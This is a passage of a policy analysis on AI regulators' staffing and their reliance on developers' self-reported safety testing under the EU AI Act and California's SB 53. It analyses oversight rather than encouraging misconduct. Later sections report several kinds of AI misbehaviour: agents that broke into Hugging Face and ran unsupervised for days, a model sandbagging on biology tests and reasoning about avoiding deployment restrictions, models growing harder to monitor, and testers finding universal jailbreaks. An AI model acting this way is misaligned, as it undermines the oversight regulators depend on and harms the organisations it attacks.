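Reported staff numbers for the safety unit vary less. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in the "evaluation unit" in late July. In September the New York Times reported about 40 in the safety unit, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. These are probably the same unit, and departures, vacancies or rounding could explain the difference. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 for the safety and compliance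 units, which would leave 31 to 35 people in compliance.

| Date | Whole AI Office | Safety unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | Not given | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| Spring 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | Not given | 36 | Stan |
| August 2026 | About 165 (uncertain) | 71 together with the compliance unit | Forkast; Politis |
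| September 2026 | Not given | About 40 | Uuk |

The Office therefore has about 40 people who might test models, but not all of them do. Virkkunen said that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity experience would help the Office judge whether a developer could prevent the theft of its model, but it would be less useful for Larkfield's trial, which requires biologists.

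The figure of 71 better reflects the number of people working on enforcement as a whole, though they have other duties too. Christoph warned in May that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU law, would strain the Office further by giving it more finished products to supervise, including those built into the largest online platforms. Checking products such as chatbots would leave engineers less time to test whether the underlying models can help with cyberattacks.

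### Pay, hiring and money

Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that recent job postings for the Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. That is good pay by the standards of academia and most European workplaces, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. Rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to improve an offer to someone it badly wants.

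The EU AI Office's hiring procedures further reduce the number of people it can recruit. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is unwritten pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among them. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that even if the Office could hire more people, the pool of European AI talent was very small. Many of the best candidates move to the United States or prefer a city with more AI companies than Brussels.

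The Office has nevertheless recruited some strong specialists. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organization RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AI Security Institute. Senior posts took longer to fill. The Commission announced the appointment of a lead scientific adviser only at the end of July 2026, about 19 months after applications closed in December 2024.

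The posts the Commission advertised this summer are contract positions. Under EU staff rules, contract staff in the Commission's own departments can usually serve for no more than six years. Contract posts are quicker to create than permanent ones and may suit a researcher who wants to return to a laboratory, but they also mean that some staff will leave just as they have come to know the providers' systems well.

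The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can pay more than normal civil service rates and, for many technical jobs, hire people of nearly any nationality. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders had deliberately freed it from much of the government's bureaucracy. In August 2025 it reported about 250 employees, some 90 of them technical. It began with £100 million (about $135 million), while the AI Office had €46.5 million (about $55 million). The two sums may cover different periods and tasks, so they are only a rough guide to what each body can spend on testing.

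But the institute isn't a regulator. No British law requires a developer to give it a model, so it depends on voluntary agreements, and it can't fine a company that misleads it. The EU has these legal powers but a smaller testing team. The institute may have succeeded in hiring partly because its researchers can spend their time on research instead of preparing court cases.

A fee on developers could give the AI Office more money without a dispute over the EU budget. The Digital Services Act already lets the Commission charge very large platforms an annual fee for their supervision, up to 0.05 percent of worldwide net income. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 has no equivalent for model providers. Christoph notes that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act began with a larger staff than the AI Office and with direct experience from competition cases.

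Voss has argued that the compliance and safety units need at least 200 people between them. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report that Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two units during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people by the end of that year and need another 49 over the following three years to reach Pour Demain's figure. That seems achievable, but ensuring that enough of the new staff can test a model will be harder.

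### The scientific panel, the adviser and contractors

The AI Office can also call on people it doesn't employ. The largest group is the scientific panel, which has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Act requires members to have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise and to be independent of AI providers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a longtime researcher on AI risk, chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

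The panel's formal starting date was August 2, 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), which warned of delay. The panel first met only shortly before the Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

The panel's sixty experts outnumber the safety unit's staff, but they are advisers with other jobs. Assuming each gives the panel ten days a year, their time would total 600 days, or about the work of three full-time employees. That time could still be very valuable, since a biologist on the panel could read Larkfield's test design in an afternoon and explain why 15 percent was a worrying result. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation, but staff would still have to obtain the records, keep them secure, follow the case for months and draft a decision that could withstand a court challenge.

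The lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety, verification and control of AI systems. He will support the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, including testing and evaluation, and his remit also covers innovation and the adoption of AI. A good adviser can keep a small team from spending months on a test that measures the wrong thing, but he can't run many tests himself.

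Regulators can also use contractors to supplement their staff. In a 2025 tender, the European Commission offered about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety, including tests for specific risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Contractors are not bound by the Commission's salary scales, and they can reuse a well-built test on several models. The Commission's AI Office can also use them to bring in specialists it needs for only a few weeks a year. But the Office still needs its own staff to specify the work and recognize a bad test, or it will come to depend on contractors instead of developers.

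### California's eleven posts

For 2026–27, California's governor proposed eleven posts across three departments to implement SB 53. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* of May 28 (2026) lists two posts at Cal OES, with $618,000 a year, and eight at the Department of Justice, with $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million afterward. It recommended approving both requests as budgeted. The Department of Technology requested one manager and a one-time $360,000 for temporary help or consultants, according to an April agenda from the same committee (2026). These proposals don't show how many of the posts the state has filled.

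| Department | Proposed posts | Proposed money | Main work under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 2 | $618,000 a year | Channels for incident reports and confidential risk summaries |
| Department of Justice | 8 | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year | Enforcement |
| Department of Technology | 1 | The post, plus $360,000 one-time | Annual review of the law's definitions |

The two Cal OES posts are for setting up one system for reporting critical safety incidents and another for developers to submit their risk summaries confidentially. The request does not mention checking the summaries or testing models. In the same budget, Cal OES asked for three posts and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for evacuating household pets. Advising hundreds of local governments takes more people than receiving reports from a few companies, but the comparison still shows that the state thought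 it was giving Cal OES a small job.

Late changes to the bill may explain some of this. In August 2025 the bill still had the Attorney General receiving and reviewing the incident reports. The Department of Justice estimated that it would need outside consultants and eight staff, whom the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in the Consumer Protection Section. The Legislature later gave the incident reports to Cal OES, too late for the fiscal analysis to include that agency's costs. The department kept its request for eight posts, so it may have more time for investigations than it first expected, but none of the listed posts is mainly for testing AI models.

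Eight people could handle between three and five cases at a time if they had the same caseload per person as a team proposed to pursue illegal online gambling. The March 5 agenda of the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review includes a request for two deputy attorneys general and a legal secretary for that team. The department expected them to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting around three years, with outside software and financial experts. The eight might handle fewer cases than this ratio suggests, because frontier developers can afford better lawyers than most gambling websites and some of the eight won't be lawyers.

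The Attorney General can assign attorneys from outside these posts to an important case, as he may already have done for the suit against OpenAI. His department has about 6,100 positions. Money could limit him more than staffing. The OpenAI suit rests largely on the Unfair Competition Law, whose penalties go into a fund that pays for consumer-protection investigations and prosecutions. The state borrowed $280 million from the fund over two years to support its general budget. The March agenda projects that the fund's balance will fall from $216 million at the end of 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27, with repayment planned for around 2027–28. This would not eliminate the SB 53 posts, which draw on the general budget, but it could leave less money for experts in a long case.

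The duties of the Department of Technology's single manager include reviewing the law's definitions each year, assessing the models' technical and social risks to the state, following international standards, and consulting academics, industry and the public. The manager is also the department's main contact with Cal OES and the Attorney General.

Governor Newsom also gave state agencies new AI work in September, when he told them to draft further AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November he proposed mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). If the Legislature adopts those proposals, California will need people who can judge whether a model is safe enough, which the eleven posts were not meant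 to do.

### New York and Illinois

New York's new office begins its duties in less than a month, but no figure for its staff or budget has been widely reported. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the office will receive the quarterly risk summaries, the ownership statements, and incident reports within 72 hours. From 2028 it must also report every year to the governor and the Legislature. The state's Attorney General will bring the main enforcement cases, but the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file its ownership statement or to correct false information in it.

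The Department of Financial Services, which will house the office, has some advantages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority under the Act as broad. The department has also enforced detailed cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers for years, so it has staff who can tell a sound security program from a poor one. This experience would help them examine how a developer protects an unreleased model, but not judge whether a biology test was any good.

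The department usually covers its costs by charging the firms it supervises. Government Technology reports that the new office will "assess" large frontier developers, which could mean evaluating them, charging them or both. Charging them would make the office's budget less dependent on the state's annual spending decisions. But because so few companies would share the cost, each would pay a noticeable part of the budget and might feel entitled to comment on how the office spent it.

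Illinois has no widely reported staffing or budget figure either. Once the outside audits begin, the auditors will do most of the technical work at the developers' expense, but state officials will still need enough technical knowledge to recognize when an audit wasn't rigorous.

### How many models could the AI Office test?

The rough calculation below gives a sense of scale. The size of the safety unit is based on the published counts, and the other figures are assumptions chosen to be plausible.

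| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Risk areas in one serious evaluation | 4 (biological and similar weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation) |
| Work on each area | 2 specialists for 6 weeks |
| Reading the developer's records and writing up | 12 specialist-weeks |
| Models with systemic risk released each year | 20 |
| Specialists in the safety unit | 25 of its 40 staff |
| Working weeks per specialist each year | 42 |
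| Share of that time free for evaluations | Half |

Evaluating one model takes 60 specialist-weeks, of which 48 go to testing four areas and 12 to the records and report. Evaluating all twenty models released each year would take 1,200 specialist-weeks. The safety unit has 25 specialists with 21 free weeks each, or 525 specialist-weeks, so it could evaluate only eight or nine of the twenty.

The number of models the unit can evaluate depends heavily on how long each evaluation takes. If specialists could reuse earlier tests and finish each evaluation in 20 specialist-weeks, the unit could cover all 20 models with time to spare. If each evaluation took 120 specialist-weeks, it could cover only four. AI agents could speed up some of the work, such as searching logs or running thousands of test questions. But the most capable agents come from the companies under investigation, and a regulator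 would have to think carefully before using a company's model to help judge that company's compliance.

The number of models that could be evaluated would grow in proportion to staff. If half of the 40 new posts went to the safety unit, with the same share of specialists as now, it could evaluate about 13 models a year. If the two units grew together from 71 staff to Pour Demain's figure of 160, with specialists still the same share of the total, they could evaluate almost exactly 20. The close match is a coincidence, since slightly different assumptions would give a different number, but it suggests that Pour Demain's figure isn't excessive. On the same assumptions, the UK institute's 90 technical staff could evaluate about 31.

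Speed is a problem even when an authority has enough staff. Six weeks of testing is a long time if the provider is already preparing the next version. Releases also come in bunches because companies respond to one another, so a unit with enough staff for the year may have too few in a busy month.

### The case for a small team

The AI Act doesn't require the Office to evaluate every model, and few companies train the most capable ones, so a small team of officials can get to know each company. They can ask precise questions instead of reading everything, and bring in specialists when needed.

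The small number of developers helps most with routine paperwork. Assuming again that six large developers file quarterly risk summaries in California, Cal OES will receive 24 a year, or about one every two weeks. Two people can easily read that many, but they would struggle to check whether the summaries are true because SB 53 gives them no power to demand the evidence behind them.

Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A few well-informed officials could write such a letter in a day or two. Judging the answers takes longer, especially the answer about monitoring, which is itself a research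 problem.

Checking a single promise is much easier than testing a whole model. If comparing one promise in a developer's framework with the logs and invoices takes three specialist-weeks, doing this for all 20 models would take 60, about a ninth of the safety unit's available time. A small team could therefore catch Larkfield's three-day trial if it chose the right promise to check and the company hadn't altered the records. Challenging the 20 percent threshold would still require separate tests and experts.

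A small team can also evaluate a random sample of models. If the Office picked eight of the 20 models at random each year, a provider that released three of them would have about an 80 percent chance of having at least one evaluated. That might be enough to make the provider careful with all three. This works only if providers believe the evaluations will happen, but the Office can order a compliance evaluation only when the information it has requested is insufficient. The Office would therefore have to start by requesting records for the models it selected, then test those for which the answers fell short.

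Expertise borrowed from other bodies also has limits. ENISA can help the AI Office with cyberattacks but not with biology. The Commission's Digital Services Act team knows how to investigate a large technology company but doesn't normally test AI models. According to Uuk, the Interface researcher Lena-Maria Böswald has recommended that the team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments. The UK institute does test models, but developers gave it access under voluntary agreements and might give it less if it passed what it learned to a regulator that can fine them. Christoph adds that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the Office's staff. In an emergency that affected several countries, their governments would turn to the same few experts for help.

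Court cases further strain a small team. A specialist who tested a model may have to explain the results to lawyers, answer the company's objections and defend the method before a judge. Two large cases could occupy most of the people who would otherwise be testing the next model.

Critics of the Commission want it to do more than ask questions. In an open letter in November, Pour Demain, two other organizations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing power and evaluation results. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Such teams could see records that officials in Brussels wouldn't know to request. But placing two people at each of eight developers would take 16 staff, or 40 percent of the safety unit, and the unit would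 have to rotate them before they began to see the people they were monitoring as colleagues.

### Moving between regulators and developers

The people best able to check a frontier developer have often worked for one. The UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and the AI Office hired Möller from Google. These recruits know what records a laboratory keeps and which tests its engineers take seriously. They may also have friends at their old company, or own shares in it that could lose value if it were fined. An authority can require recruits to sell their shares, or it can exclude them from cases involving that company. But in a small office, the excluded person may be the only one who understands the system in question.

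Some contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues have moved to government or AI companies, according to its list of contributors. Michael Chen, who worked on the report at the University of Oxford, has joined Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was in the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. None of this implies improper conduct. Chen's move could make a real difference at Cal OES, which planned only two posts for SB 53, but the companies are also hiring people who know in detail how California might enforce the law.

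EU rules require former Commission staff to report any new job for two years after leaving, and the Commission can forbid or restrict a job that conflicts with its interests. The rules can stop a former official from working on a case against the AI Office, but they can't stop staff from leaving. According to Transformer, at least two people moved from the AI Office to the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025. Even when someone moves to another public body, the Office must find a replacement, who will need months to learn which records each developer keeps and what the Office has already asked to see.

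## How far regulators depend on developers' own statements

Almost everything a regulator knows about Larkfield's biology trial comes from Larkfield. The company designed the trial, ran it, picked the figures to publish and wrote the account that officials read. A regulator with more staff could read that account more critically but would still depend on it, because most of the information regulators get under these laws comes from what developers are required to write about themselves.

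### Who writes each document

A developer writes its own safety framework, and no official has to approve it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of the company's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the account of how each kind of harm might happen and recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas SB 53's "catastrophic risk" starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The framework is older than SB 53, which may explain the difference, but SB 53 still covers a wide range of harm that the framework was not written to address.

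Developers publish the transparency report when they release a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, lets them include it in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports the model's hacking ability on three sets of tests that OpenAI selected, one of which it built itself. Outside companies and two government institutes also tested the model, and OpenAI summarized their findings. The section on safeguards against hacking summarizes a longer internal report, which contained details that OpenAI considered unsuitable for publication. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group relied on the internal report when it judged the safeguards sufficient.

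SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. However, the Act requires only summaries of risk assessments, and leaving something out of a summary is not obviously a redaction. Larkfield would have to explain blacking out a paragraph about its second, worse trial, but if it never wrote the paragraph, readers would not see that anything was missing.

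Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using models internally. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final Act keeps them confidential and limits access within Cal OES to staff who need to know. The Act requires summaries every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, according to the agency's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Because the duty covers "any assessment" of such risk, a developer that did little assessment would not have much to report, although its framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use.

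The EU AI Office can see more of the raw results. It can demand technical documentation that covers test methods and results. The Code of Practice also asks signatories to include in their model reports at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the Office wants them. With a biologist's help, an official could read five of the pathogen plans from Larkfield's trial and judge whether the experts had been too quick to mark them as failures, although Larkfield would have drawn the samples itself.

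| Document | Who writes it | Who chooses the tests | Who sees the raw results | What the reader may not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (states) | Developer | Developer | Not applicable | Redacted passages |
| Transparency report (states) | Developer | Developer | Developer, and outside evaluators for their own tests | Redacted passages and anything the summary omits |
| Summary of internal risk (Cal OES) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Anything the summary omits; the public sees nothing |
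| Model report and technical documentation (AI Office) | Developer | Developer, within the Code's rules if it signed | Developer; the AI Office sees samples and can request more | Whatever the Office doesn't know to request |

### Standards that developers write for themselves

SB 53's penalties for broken promises give developers a reason to write vague ones, and the Act sets no minimum for what developers must promise in their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company could write that it does essentially nothing because it considers the risks unimportant. That would attract very bad publicity, so a more likely problem is a promise that sounds firm but depends on the company's own judgment. In its framework, for example, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An official might prove that OpenAI never assessed whether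 its safeguards were sufficient, but it would be much harder to prove that its assessment was wrong.

Developers can also drop a promise by revising the framework, and no official can refuse the change. The new version wouldn't excuse an earlier breach.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how hard it can be to judge compliance even with a promise that sounds strict. OpenAI's framework has two main danger levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suited to that level. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical-level cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development.

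Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run of that type was still on hold. It said some work on Astra met new security requirements, while much of the rest stayed paused. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was also rewriting the framework.

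These were substantial precautions, but it's unclear whether they amounted to the promised halt. OpenAI could argue that "cannot rule out" is not the same as reaching the threshold, or that the halt lasts only until it has specified the new standards, which it can do by itself. An official would struggle to show that OpenAI broke its promise, though OpenAI would have almost as much trouble showing compliance.

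### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 depended on the meaning of one clause. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, a precaution it took because the model had crossed the company's warning thresholds on all three sets of tests. Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation and the company's reply.

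These safeguards are meant to protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving its developer or sabotaging research. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High hacking ability and "long-range autonomy," the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

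The dispute arises from the layout of a table in the framework. In the row for High cybersecurity capability, one column describes the possible harm and the next lists the safeguards. The safeguards column requires misalignment safeguards of a High standard for "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears only in the harm column.

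The Midas Project's interpretation fits the plain wording of the clause better than OpenAI's does. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, read the clause the same way in 2025, before anyone had a stake in the answer, though it qualified that reading with "probably." OpenAI's interpretation isn't absurd, because the column heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific" guidelines, and a reader could take each safeguard to apply only where the risk beside it exists.

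In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework's wording was ambiguous and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. If the note in the system card changed the framework's meaning, OpenAI arguably had to publish a modified framework with a justification within 30 days, but it had no such duty if the note only explained the original meaning.

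Even if OpenAI is right about the clause, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on measures of completing tasks unaided.

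An official could reasonably reach either conclusion from the results in the system card. OpenAI itself wrote that the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy," and a US government institute saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages.

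To win a penalty, the Attorney General would have to show that the model had reached High, even though OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this out. He would also have to show that OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale. The framework doesn't define large-scale use, and only OpenAI can document how much it uses the model. Proving that the safeguards were missing might be easier. The system card describes after-the-fact review of internal use, which OpenAI conceded would not be adequate protection for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

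A court would then have to interpret the clause. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favor the state. But a framework isn't a contract, and courts also tend to resolve doubts in the defendant's favor when a law imposes penalties. SB 53 doesn't settle which approach applies.

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's Office told her it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office has since announced no finding about GPT-5.3-Codex. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, a tenth of the figure in an earlier draft of the bill.

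The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, Nolan reported that the models had apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said this was clearly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. He and others also thought the models might have reached the Critical threshold, though Johnston accepted that its definition was open to dispute. The definition refers to finding unknown security flaws "of all severity levels," and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

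### Bans on false statements

If a developer's promise is too vague to break, an enforcer may do better to check whether the developer told the truth about it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large frontier developers to make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans aren't limited to official filings, so they could cover an interview, a blog post or OpenAI's statement to Nolan that it was complying.

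The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances." The Legislature added this exception in the late amendments that narrowed the bill. Because a statement must meet both conditions, an enforcer doesn't always have to prove that the developer lied. If Larkfield's chief executive sincerely believed that the trial had run for two weeks but never asked anyone, she might have acted in good faith without being reasonable.

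The Attorney General would have to prove that a statement was false or misleading and that the error was material, which presumably means important enough to affect a reasonable reader's view of the risk. A court would probably expect the developer to show that the good-faith exception applied, but no court has ruled on this. The Act also does not specify whose good faith counts if, for example, a press officer honestly repeats a figure that an engineer at the same company knows is wrong.

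Larkfield's false claim of a two-week trial would be the easiest to disprove, once the state had the log. The omission of the second trial would be harder to challenge, because every published sentence could be true and the state would have to argue that the summary as a whole was misleading. A vague opinion, such as "our safeguards are strong," would be harder still to disprove.

Under European law, a provider can be fined for intentionally or negligently giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request under Article 91. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which puts pressure on providers to check their answers before sending them. If a provider volunteers a misleading model report, the Commission might instead have to treat the report as evidence that the provider failed in its underlying duties.

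Older consumer laws can reach some statements that SB 53's exception would protect. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a business practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't mean to deceive. In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI gave misleading assurances about monitoring and secure test environments. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, some of its earlier assurances may have been sincere. Under SB 53, the dispute would then be over whether OpenAI's confidence was reasonable, given the warning signs the state accuses it of ignoring or missing. Alabama is investigating the same events under its own deceptive-practices law and has subpoenaed OpenAI's records, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into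 OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

OpenAI's descriptions of its monitoring also show how a true statement can leave a wrong impression. In February, it described a large system that covered all internal use of its Codex coding tools "using standard scaffolds," meaning the usual software around the model. In August, it explained that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs and had not covered every run in which models could use tools. The two statements are consistent, but a reader who missed the February qualification could easily have thought OpenAI was monitoring more than it was.

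A ban on misleading statements may also encourage silence. The LessWrong discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk because anything they say could be used against them. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The objection is stronger for statements that developers make voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, didn't have to admit that its framework was ambiguous, and the admission might be used against it.

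### When an honest report is wrong

Bans on false statements do little when a developer reports its results truthfully but has misunderstood its own model. A safety test usually shows what the model did for particular testers on a particular day. If the testers failed to get a dangerous answer, the model may be unable to give one, or they may not have tried hard enough.

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card shows how much the results of safety testing depend on the testers' effort and skill. OpenAI asked outside testers to find a universal "jailbreak," a way of phrasing requests that would reliably get past its safety filter. They spent 1,375 hours and found six complete ones. OpenAI observed that skilled groups succeeded faster, while some less skilled groups spent longer and found none. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. A company that had hired only the weaker groups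 could have truthfully reported that many hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak.

Scoring rules also affect the results that developers report. In OpenAI's simulated computer networks, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Under that rule, a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would have about an 81 percent chance of passing (1 − 0.9¹⁶), compared with 10 percent if it were allowed only one attempt. Both figures would be accurate, but a busy official might draw opposite conclusions from them.

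Developers can also give small differences in test scores too much weight. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to count as High. That model scored 87 percent on the consistency test, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so if it did the same for both models, they differed by about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.3-Codex also did much better in the simulated networks, so the classification didn't depend only on the consistency test.

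Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. A dangerous model could look safe if it deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex for deceptive behavior and found that it sometimes underperformed on biology and chemistry questions. Apollo also documented cases in which the model's written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment, though it found low rates of covert deception overall. If Larkfield's model held back, the biologists might produce fewer workable plans than with a fully cooperative model, and Larkfield would publish its 15 percent figure in good faith.

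Developers often look for misaligned behavior by reading a model's visible reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. This method may be losing some of its value, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI cited its own monitoring as evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low tendency toward misalignment. Developers will probably keep making such claims, and may believe them, but the evidence behind them may be getting weaker.

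Careful developers reduce these errors. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts refusals to answer as successes, so that a cautious model doesn't look incapable. It also lists the weaknesses of each hacking test. Such caveats help officials judge the results, and they help the company because a report that includes them is harder to call misleading. SB 53 doesn't require either practice. A developer with poor tests can fully comply if it follows its framework and describes the results fairly.

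### The case for relying on developers

The strongest reason to rely on developers is that they know the most about their models. They can watch a model throughout its training, test versions without safeguards and see problems that officials wouldn't know to ask about. The Assembly analysis cites tobacco companies' concealment of what they knew about smoking and cancer to argue for making AI companies disclose their risk assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation uses the same history to argue that disclosure isn't enough, because the tobacco companies also distorted the evidence. Both arguments have merit. A reporting duty should bring out most of what an honest developer has discovered, including some unwelcome findings, but it will bring out little that the developer never looked for.

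Public statements also create legal risk for the companies that make them. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its framework faced mainly embarrassment. Now it can be penalized for ignoring the framework and sued over statements about it. This should discourage clear falsehoods about things that leave records, such as the length of a trial or the number of testers, because an employee or a later investigation could expose them. It will do less to prevent selective summaries and optimistic judgments.

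Rivals, researchers and advocacy groups can read published documents at no cost to the state. The Midas Project found the apparent conflict over GPT-5.3-Codex within days, without a subpoena, by comparing OpenAI's framework with its account of the release. Outsiders are good at finding contradictions between documents and weak promises within them. They could have criticized Larkfield's 20 percent threshold on the day it appeared. They can also test a released model and might find it more capable than its developer reported, though they would rarely learn whether the developer had lied or tested badly. Comparing companies is harder because system cards vary widely in detail. The Assembly analysis warns that this can make some models seem safer than others only because their developers wrote different amounts about them.

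Outsiders can't check the summaries of internal risk that developers send to Cal OES, because rivals and researchers never see them and can't test unreleased models. The ban on false statements covers these summaries, but Cal OES can't demand the results behind them. OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing, which is the kind of work the public learns least about and for which the state relies most on the developer's word.

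## Outside evaluators and auditors

An outsider could check the account that officials now take on trust, if Larkfield gave them access. Their role would determine what they could establish. An evaluator tests a model, and might repeat the biology trial with new biologists. An auditor checks conduct against a standard, and would compare the trial's log with the two weeks Larkfield promised in its framework. An inspector has public authority, and could demand the log whether or not Larkfield agreed.

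An auditor might prove that the trial lasted three days without learning whether the model is dangerous. Most outsiders who have worked on frontier models have been evaluators, such as the companies and government institutes that tested GPT-5.3-Codex. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more broadly, to cover both testing models and checking developers' conduct, with deep access to non-public information. It reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When developers grant more access, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes.

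### Which laws require an outsider

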